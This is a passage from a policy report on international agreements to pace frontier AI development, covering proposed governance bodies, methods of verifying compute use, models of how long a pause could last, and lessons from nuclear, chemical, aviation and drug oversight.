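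The consortium would end the race among its members. Its scientists could spend a year on a safety problem without worrying that a competitor would overtake them, which no company can do now. Inspectors would also have a simpler job, because any large training run outside the consortium would be illegal and they would not have to judge whether it was safe.

The hardest part is the ban on development outside the consortium. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside its political feasibility and the rules needed to enforce it, so they do not say what would happen to a country that ignored the ban. The members would also need a way to decide how fast their own project should go. A member government that expected military or economic advantages could press the consortium to move faster, much as investors press a company.

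Later proposals borrow parts of the idea. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* combines central control of compute with the threat that states will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. The organisation it proposes would at first make decisions somewhat as the European Coal and Steel Community did, through which six countries pooled control of industries they had needed for war.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes joint development without a ban, and for a very different purpose. It suggests that "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China, should build frontier AI together, and cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The plan is meant to keep these countries from becoming dependent on China or on American companies, which control about three quarters of the world's AI compute.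 The aim is understandable, but a successful project would add another competitor at the frontier. It would help control the pace of development only if its members used their new position to bargain for a slowdown.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organisation that would certify countries rather than individual companies or models. Companies would still develop AI, and national regulators would supervise them. The organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator applied them. Members would refuse to import goods that an uncertified country had made using AI, and could refuse to sell it chips.

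One proposed model is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments oversee air safety. Under a similar design for AI, national regulators would inspect companies, which suits governments that do not want foreigners doing it. An AI body of this kind would also need far fewer staff than one that examined every training run. But an audit of a regulator can miss a dangerous project, particularly if the regulator has missed it too.

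The trade ban would have more leverage than the chip agreement, because China could make its own chips but would still want to sell cars and electronics abroad. But the ban would also be very expensive to use. AI already plays some part in making many products, so if the United States or China lost its certificate, members would have to give up much of their trade with one of the two largest economies. Both countries may therefore not believe the threat. The organisation in the 2023 proposal would also cover only civilian AI, so a government could comply fully and still build a dangerous system in a military laboratory. The consortium's ban and MIRI's limits are meant to apply to states as well as companies.

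The table sets the designs side by side. The last column describes how each one would end if it worked as intended.

| Design | Who belongs | Who decides | What is banned or licensed | Who inspects | What follows a breach | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | US and China first, then as many countries as possible | A council of the US and China, which can grow | Large training runs and some research banned, medium runs licensed | Coalition inspectors and national intelligence services | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | When alignment and other conditions are met |
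| Plan A | US and China first, then others with AI programmes or chip industries | The two powers, by bargaining | AI above a shared limit, which rises over time | Each side's auditors in the other's data centres | Bargaining, with destruction of compute as the last resort | When AI is aligned, around 2040 in the scenario |
| Four linked institutions | Countries with certified regulation, and US allies in the partnership | National regulators, under an international agency | Large training runs and releases licensed | National regulators, monitored by the agency | No more imported chips | Open-ended |
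| Multinational AGI Consortium | Countries that sign | Members collectively | All advanced AI development outside the consortium banned | Members, on their own territory | Left open | Open-ended |
| International AI Organisation | Certified countries | National regulators, under international standards | Whatever the standards require of civilian AI | National regulators, audited by the organisation | Loss of trade and possibly of chips | Open-ended |

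### Which part could come first?

None of these bodies could start work at full strength, and several of their proponents have suggested smaller first steps. Scher and colleagues would begin with measures to build confidence and make AI development more transparent, then add restrictions as governments became more worried. They say that neither the United States nor China was concerned enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

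*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the treaty proposals made since 2023 and recommends one that could use existing institutions. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. The international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Member countries would first have to pass laws giving their institutes that power, and China would have to join the network or set up an equivalent.

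The AI Futures Project's Plan A puts an international deal before serious domestic regulation. In August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on pacing, the group wrote that it might be good to start with domestic regulation instead. Its members argue that this would slow China as well, because Chinese companies train partly on the outputs of American models, and the American methods they could steal would be less advanced. If they are right, the United States would lose less of its lead than opponents of a unilateral slowdown fear. The benefit would shrink as Chinese companies came to rely more on their own research.

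In November, Larsen and Dean, who also co-wrote Plan A, proposed a first step. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) calls for companies to regularly disclose how they divide their compute, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and then to shift some compute from capability research to customers and safety work. By their rough estimate, a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to set up Plan A or MIRI's agreement. For comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear arms in 1991.

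## Could cheating be detected, and how long would an agreement hold?

To catch a country cheating on an agreement to slow AI, inspectors would have to know where the AI chips are, what they are used for, and whether anyone is still doing forbidden research. Finding the chips is the easiest of these, and policing research is the hardest.

### Where are the chips?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, review the available methods, assuming that a well-resourced government is trying to evade them. They would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few factories make the chips, whereas a cheat could split a training run between many small sites that are hard to notice. Inspectors would count the chips at the factory or in existing data centres, then use visits and security cameras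 to make sure none left. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let the inspectors in.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem, because sales records show who bought a chip but not who has it now. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites six news outlets that found evidence of large-scale smuggling into China. Their reports add up to tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. According to CNAS, most of the Chinese sellers whom reporters interviewed used shell companies abroad and simple tricks such as relabelling shipments as tea or toys.

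Records can still reveal that chips are missing. If Nvidia had sold ten million chips and inspectors found 9.8 million, they would know that at most 200,000 were hidden, and fewer if some had broken. But they would not know which country had them.

Satellites offer a separate check on large sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that companies' announcements did not always match the construction visible from space. An image can show that a data centre is growing, but not what its chips are computing.

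Chips could also report their location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. No foreign inspector would have to enter the building, and the chip would reveal only its general location. However, the chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

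The wrong customer may be using a chip even if it is in the right place, so inspectors need to know what chips are being used for as well as where they are. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls renting chips remotely "a path of least resistance" for organisations that US export controls prevent from buying them.

### What are the chips doing?

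One way to detect cheating is to account for every hour of each chip's time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what 7.1 million of them were used for, 100,000 remain unexplained. If the chips are Nvidia H100s running at half speed, that is enough for about a fifth of the smallest training run that MIRI's agreement would ban.

Inspectors could check the declared work by rerunning a sample of it and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

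Inspectors would not need to see any code if they limited the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chip answering customers sends out little more than text. Inspectors could, for example, allow fast links within groups of 128 chips but only very slow links between groups. The chips could then serve customers efficiently but would be bad at large training runs. This probably needs only small changes to existing equipment, but it would work less well if developers learned to train models with less data passing between chips.

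Electricity use may also reveal training. Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought a determined cheat would be difficult to catch this way, but Kimpson (2026) got much better results than that suggests in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He measured a chip's current from outside with a coil and built a detector using only examples of permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short recordings of training, even when he used five different tricks to disguise it. When he alternated hidden training with permitted work, a continuous monitor caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

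The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with a sensor on each of its 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore isolated ones, since a large training run should set off thousands of sensors together. More seriously, the monitor has to learn from a recording of only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors make that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

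A more ambitious method would attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip to compare the chip's memory contents with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version within two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Researchers are working on ways to detect cheating, and more than 100 people met in May 2026 to discuss them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. But on 1 December, David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the tools were still not ready to deploy. A pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would make a pause harder to break, and much cheaper because the data centres could reopen for customers.

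### Is anyone still doing forbidden research?

A researcher may need very few chips to test a new algorithm. Whistleblowers and interviews are the most promising way to find such work, and Scher and Thiergart note that both methods have a strong precedent and can expose almost any kind of violation. They work best in large projects, where more people know the secret. To prevent leaks, a government could choose loyal staff for a small military laboratory and threaten them with prison. As AI agents do more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people who might talk, though the agents will need chips that inspectors might find.

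Testing the other side's models would show whether they stayed below an agreed capability limit. Inspectors would need to be sure they were testing the model actually in use. A protected area of a chip could run only software both sides had approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a government, and the tests are still immature.

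| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory monitoring | How many new chips exist | Possible now, with access | Misses chips sold earlier |
| Sales records | Who bought existing chips | Possible now | Smuggling and shell companies |
| Visits and cameras | Whether declared chips stay in place | Possible now, with access | Misses undeclared sites |
| Location reports from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Needs new or modified chips | Theft of a chip's secret key |
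| Running declared work again | Whether the operator described it honestly | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Risk of leaking secrets |
| Slow links between chips | Prevents large training runs | Close to existing technology | Training that needs less communication |
| Power sensors | Training disguised as permitted work | Laboratory test | Dishonest baseline recordings |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret research, chips or models | Possible now | Small, loyal or frightened teams |

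### How many chips could stay hidden?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips under Plan A. Astral Codex Ten explains that most are in data centres the size of small cities that use as much electricity as power plants produce, and that customer records should lead to most of the others.

The figure is a judgement about a search that nobody has tried. The argument about giant data centres is convincing, but the argument about customer records is less so because of smuggling. For chips made in China, companies such as Huawei would also hold the records, and the Chinese government might be the one cheating.

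The AI Futures Project calculates that a country running a secret project on the remaining 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to set off an explosion in AI capabilities and gain a decisive advantage. The monitored data centres would have about 66 times as many chips, and the hidden stock could not easily grow because every new chip would go to a monitored site.

A hidden 1.5% is still a lot of chips. If China had four million chips as powerful as an H100 (an invented figure), 1.5% would be 60,000. Running at half speed, those could pass MIRI's limit for a training run in about nine hours. Finding 98.5% might therefore be enough for Plan A, which aims to keep secret projects far behind the open ones, but not for an agreement meant to stop all training above that limit.

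Anthropic's warning that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos is compatible with the 98.5% estimate, because a giant data centre is easy to see from space but a training run inside it is not. Anthropic points out that the inputs are general-purpose, so the same chips can train a model or answer customers. This makes even noticing a violation much harder than with other technologies, and proving that there is none is harder still. A country could declare every chip it owned and still cheat inside a declared data centre if it could fool the monitors.

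### How much time would there be to respond?

Detecting cheating helps only if the other side still has time to react. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how that time changes when two countries, one six months behind the other, stop improving their AI but continue safety research.

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. At first, 81% of its progress comes from learning from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. The leader therefore has 12 months to discover a secret breakout and restart its own programme. The gap and the catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project.

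Gan then gives each outcome a score, chosen for illustration. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If the other side catches it in time, the race resumes and the cheat gets only 1.0. With a probability *p* of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This is true when *p* is at least 32%. The inspectors therefore have to catch enough cheats, though not all of them, before the follower draws level. If the follower can draw level in half the time, the inspectors must work at twice the intensity.

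Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the start, enough monitoring costs each of them 0.86 points, so the agreement is worthwhile.

But the countries keep acquiring chips during the pause. Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that begins later starts with more of it and catches up sooner:

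| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Below the limit of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower needs only 6.89 months to catch up. After that, at least one country would do better to race than to pay for enough monitoring. The capability gap between the two countries' existing models hasn't changed by then, so anyone tracking only that gap would miss the growing danger.

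The date moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the model covers |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
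| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never worthwhile |
| The follower's time to catch a cheating leader also shrinks | 12.4 |

Gan calls 18.9 months a boundary for these inputs, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The more reliable result is that the time to respond shrinks in every version that starts with any. Gan suggests negotiators could tighten the standard for detection as the pause goes on, or schedule an earlier restart.

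The standard of deterrence is also low. If inspectors catch 32% of secret breakouts in time, 68% succeed. A government that wanted fewer than 10% to succeed would need six times as much monitoring. That would mean giving up about 5.2 points, more than three times what either country would give up.

The threat to resume racing must also be believable. The scores assume fairly mild risks, with a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but Gan's simulation of a race at full speed gives 80%. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower pull ahead than resume racing, so the follower has no reason to fear being caught cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is then worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the simulated risk of a race is 28%, the countries gain so little by cooperating that the agreement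 is worthwhile for only a few days.

In this model, a breakout is tempting only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader's paused AI, but the leader is still the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts, because its research is much faster.

### Why Plan A could last longer

Plan A's pause runs from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as in Gan's example. Most of the difference comes from how much the inspectors can see. In Gan's example, the cheat secretly uses its whole AI programme, and the inspectors would take 31 months on average to notice. In Plan A, they constantly monitor nearly all the chips. A cheat could either work in secret with the 1.5% of chips that are hidden or openly take over the monitored data centres.

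Gan's equations give a result close to Plan A's for a secret project of that size. Suppose the two countries are equally advanced, and one has a hidden project with 1.5% of a leading developer's compute. If the project uses all of this compute for research and never adds a chip, it would need about 8 years to make the progress that a developer at full speed makes in the first 12 months of the takeoff period, and about 15 years to complete the period. The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade is therefore reasonable if the hidden stock of chips is that small and doesn't grow.

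An open breakout would be much faster. After a five-year pause in which compute doubled every six months, a country that used all of its chips could make the same 12 months' progress in about 16 days. If compute had doubled only once a year, it would need about three months. The other side would notice immediately but have very little time to act. The AI Futures Project therefore wants each country to be able to destroy the other's new data centres.

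Plan A's longer horizon therefore depends on monitors that a government cannot fool and a threat that it believes. If a country could disguise training inside its declared data centres, it could cheat with far more than 1.5% of its chips, and Gan's much shorter horizon would be the better estimate.

### Better algorithms and worse relations

Better algorithms are the strongest reason to doubt that a secret project would need a decade. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of algorithmic progress that cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that rate continued, in a little under four years the hidden 1.5% could do a training run that would originally have needed the entire stock. Progress might slow if fewer developers could run large experiments, but under Plan A companies would publish whatever they did find.

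A university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Astral Codex Ten accepts that no agreement based on verification could survive this, because anybody could hide a few machines. Preventing it might take authoritarian controls or a general economic slowdown, so Plan A aims to solve alignment before it happens.

An agreement can also fail for reasons unrelated to chips. Astral Codex Ten mentions the New START nuclear treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine and which expired in 2026. The blog concludes that governments should plan to get what they need from an AI agreement within a decade or two.

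### The gap between the United States and China

US chip controls affect both how far behind China is and how easily inspectors could check an agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecast that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* forecasts that no Chinese chip will match Nvidia's H100 until late 2027, five years after the H100's release. But if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would get more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

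Chinese companies have reduced the effect of the controls by renting chips abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, 2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

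In Gan's model, limiting what the follower learns from the leader gains more time than restricting its chips. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3 months, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader raises it to 14.9 months. This result assumes that a Chinese developer gets most of its progress from American ones. If the Chinese developer relied more on its own research, chip controls would matter more.

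Gan also finds that a domestic slowdown can increase the combined risk from both countries if the follower keeps racing. That risk is 80% when both go at full speed. A US risk ceiling raises it to 97%, because the delay comes late and lets the follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. Minimum compute shares instead reduce it to 41%. These results assume that the danger ends when either country completes the takeoff period. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower also completes the period, the minimum shares reduce the risk only from 99% to 86%.

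Chip controls both help and hinder inspectors. They keep chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate. But they also encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are among the hardest to find. The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China could make significant numbers of chips in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing the controls as poorly as it has, or in the late 2030s if it enforces them strictly. Either date could fall before or during Plan A's pause, so foreign auditors would have to be inside Chinese factories well before then.

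The size of the gap also affects whether China would want to keep an agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten, an enforced tie would appeal to China because it is losing the race. But a simple freeze would preserve the US lead. In Gan's example, if the leader could expect 55% of control over the future instead of 50%, the follower would gain less by cooperating and be more tempted to cheat. The last worthwhile month would then fall from 18.9 to 10.8. Plan A avoids this by letting Chinese companies catch up. Once the two countries are level, however, a country that cheats successfully is ahead from the first day.

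## What do earlier oversight bodies show?

Plan A would require governments to let in foreign inspectors. Governments have sometimes done this to control other dangerous technologies, but usually after years of argument and on weaker terms than first proposed. National regulators have moved faster, and their records give some idea of the harm delay can do.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its government set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. The lead technical adviser was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. In their report, quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*, the advisers concluded that a ban would provide no security if it relied only on inspection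 "and similar police-like methods".

*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the proposed Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own all uranium and thorium mines, oversee every nuclear plant and license peaceful uses. It would also do leading research, because an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to negotiate. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto, and presented the plan on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban nuclear weapons first and discuss checks afterwards. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any willingness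 to compromise. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. One obstacle was that the plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, and that the plan asked it to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

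Another obstacle to international control of atomic weapons was a conflict between openness and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them a great deal about the Soviet Union, which they might soon be fighting. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors and was already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials were not very keen on an agreement either, because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. Much of the argument was about the Security Council veto, although it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, whatever the Council's voting rules.

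An AI agreement could easily repeat the Baruch Plan's mistake about the order of steps, for example by making China declare all its chips while American companies kept their lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The comparison makes Plan A's decision to let Chinese companies catch up look more sensible, although that decision is also why the plan is hard to sell in Washington.

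The idea of owning the mines also depended on uranium being rare. By the 1950s prospectors had found too much for it to work. Controlling AI chips depends on scarcity in the same way.

### Nuclear inspection before and after Iraq

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in December 1953, mainly to reverse the arms race by reducing both superpowers' stocks of bomb material. It opened in 1957 as a much weaker body than the authority Oppenheimer had wanted. In *Looking back*, Fischer (2007), a South African diplomat who helped draft the agency's statute, writes that when it opened, none of its four main tasks looked likely to be carried out soon, and that it struggled into the mid-1960s.

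The International Atomic Energy Agency's first inspection agreement, in January 1959, covered only one small Japanese reactor but still met strong opposition. The Soviet Union called inspections a "spider's web" for trapping developing countries, and India distrusted controls on its young nuclear industry. The agency's first general rules, from 1961, required inspectors to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit. The host government chose their airport and route, and could have officials accompany them everywhere.

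Soviet policy changed in 1963, probably in large part because of worries about West Germany's nuclear programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. In 1971, 17 years after Eisenhower's speech, the agency approved a system covering all of a country's declared nuclear material. To win over West Germany and Japan, which feared industrial espionage, the negotiators agreed that inspectors would normally visit only certain points in declared plants.

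Iraq exploited that limit for about ten years. It had ratified the treaty in 1969, but in the 1980s it had thousands of people secretly working on three ways of enriching uranium and on a bomb design. Fischer explains in his history of the agency that its routine inspections had correctly found no significant diversion of declared material, because the secret programme didn't use any.

The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council ordered inspections, and Iraq had to agree to let inspectors go anywhere without notice. A defector and American intelligence helped them decide where to look. At one site Iraqi officials refused them entry, but the inspectors saw lorries taking enrichment equipment away. In September the Iraqis held inspectors in a car park for four days after the inspectors refused to hand over documents they had found. The head of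 the UN's special commission estimated that Iraq could have had enough material for a bomb within 12 to 18 months.

Hans Blix, who ran the agency, concluded that inspectors could find secret work if they had intelligence about suspicious sites, an unconditional right to visit them at short notice, and the Security Council's backing. The agency already had the legal power to inspect undeclared sites but had never used it.

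Member states then negotiated a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which each country decides whether to accept. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) reports that 137 countries had it in force alongside full inspections in 2024. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. In 61 others it could vouch only for the declared material, because it was still checking for secret activities. More than thirty years after Iraq, the agency still gives full assurance for only a minority of countries, although it made nearly 3,000 field checks in 2025 and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

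A government can also stop cooperating. The IAEA estimated that, before the American and Israeli attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. In June 2026, Iran still had not told the agency how much of the uranium had survived or where it was (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. Nuclear inspectors deserve some of the credit, but so do American alliances and pressure, and nobody can separate their effects. Fischer thinks the inspections have worked largely because of American initiatives and support. An AI agency would start without that American support as long as the US government rejects international regulation.

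The agency carries out inspections and also helps countries use nuclear technology. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends this combination as a model for AI. Countries accepted inspections partly because they wanted access to American reactors. However, Summerscales notes that some countries that received peaceful nuclear help, including India and Pakistan, later built weapons. If an AI body rewarded its members with chips, some of the chips would probably end up in military projects.

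### Inspecting private chemical plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may be a more useful precedent for AI companies, because its inspectors routinely enter private factories. Negotiations on the treaty it enforces began in earnest in Geneva in 1980, governments signed the treaty in 1993, and inspections began in 1997.

A factory that makes pesticides or plastics may be able to make a nerve agent or its ingredients. Companies therefore declare what they produce, and inspectors check a selection of sites, usually with two to five days' notice. The treaty protects commercial secrets through a procedure called managed access. A company may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers or limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random, provided it gives them another way to confirm that it isn't making weapons. Similar rules might let an inspector confirm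 what a data centre's chips were doing without copying the model.

The OPCW carries out about 240 industrial inspections in a normal year, and roughly 5,000 sites are eligible, so an average site would wait about 20 years for a visit, though the riskiest are inspected more often. A member that suspects cheating can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and only a three-quarters majority of the executive council can block it. No member has ever done so, even though OPCW investigators later found that Syria's air force had used sarin after Syria joined. A government that asks for an inspection risks finding nothing and facing a similar demand in return.

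The organisation's main achievement is easier to measure than the IAEA's. By July 2023 members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared, though 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. Much of the chemical industry had supported the treaty, which restricts trade with countries that stay out. But nerve agents were never an important part of that industry's business, whereas the product that inspectors might restrict is most of OpenAI's or Anthropic's business.

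### Aviation and physics

In 1944, governments signed the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which came into being in 1947. It sets safety standards, and each government applies them to its own airlines or tells ICAO where its rules differ. For decades nobody systematically checked whether governments did this.

That changed after January 1990, when a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and 73 people died. In 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration began to assess how well foreign governments supervised their airlines. If a government failed, its airlines could not add flights to the United States. ICAO made its own audits of governments mandatory in 1999, but it still cannot ground an airline. Much of the pressure therefore comes from the United States and the European Union, which can close large markets to them.

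Flying has become far safer: Barnett and Reig Torra calculated in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better aircraft and training account for much of the improvement, most of which came before the mandatory audits. The proposals to certify countries' AI regulators rely on the same combination of audits and market pressure. That combination would be least effective against the United States, whose market was so important in making the aviation system work.

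CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, has no inspectors. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint European laboratory in 1949, twelve governments founded CERN in 1954, and its first accelerator started up in 1957. The members share the cost, and the founding convention excludes military work and requires CERN to make its results public. CERN has been very successful scientifically, most famously in discovering the Higgs boson in 2012.

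CERN did not stop others from competing. The Soviet Union and the United States built their own accelerators, and Fermilab, near Chicago, was searching for the Higgs boson at the same time as CERN. In physics this competition was mostly healthy. A joint AI laboratory on the same terms could do valuable safety research, but it would have no authority over how fast others developed AI.

### Drug approval

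The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a choice like the one an alignment body would face. If it approves a drug too early, the drug may harm patients, and if it waits too long, patients go without a drug that would have helped them.

Before 1962, a manufacturer had to show that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it if the FDA did not object in time. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly objected to thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide, but the official US count was 17. In October 1962, about 18 months after Senator Estes Kefauver introduced a drug bill, Congress required manufacturers to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

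The new rules removed bad drugs. A review of about 3,400 products first marketed under the old law found more than 1,000 ineffective. But Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to 16. He calculated that the law cost patients as much as a 5–10% tax on their drugs. Other economists replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries, so the law probably caused only part of it.

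In a 1985 article in the journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Dale Gieringer estimated that the FDA's extra strictness compared with foreign regulators prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties a decade, while its delays led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths. Even on the figures most favourable to the FDA, the delays did about twice as much harm as the strictness prevented.

Estimates of lives lost to delay are uncertain, though, because they assume that the delayed drug would have worked as hoped. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a British heart drug, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then found that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the 1970s. Practolol may still have saved more people than it harmed, but nobody could have known either way from its early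 results.

Some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers rather than from strict standards. From 1992 the FDA charged manufacturers fees and used the money to hire reviewers, and review times fell by about half. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn caused the loss of at most 56,000. A licensing body for AI could therefore cause a lot of unnecessary delay if it had too few qualified staff, and it would have to compete for them with the world's richest technology companies.

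Drug regulators also have better evidence than an AI regulator would. They can compare thousands of patients who took a drug with thousands who did not. They can also usually withdraw a drug that proves harmful. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that by early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Most were narrow systems whose performance FDA reviewers could assess, and none used generative AI.

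### Nuclear power licensing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in January 1975. It took over inspectors and licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A company needed one licence to build a plant and another to run it. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the commission added many requirements, and some companies had to rebuild parts of plants already under construction.

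Orders for new reactors in the United States collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Companies ordered 28 reactors in 1974, four in 1975 and two in 1978. These dates do not fit well with the common view that regulation ended reactor building. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, just as borrowing became more expensive. The US Energy Information Administration studied the cancellations in 1983 and gave lower demand and trouble raising money as the main reasons.

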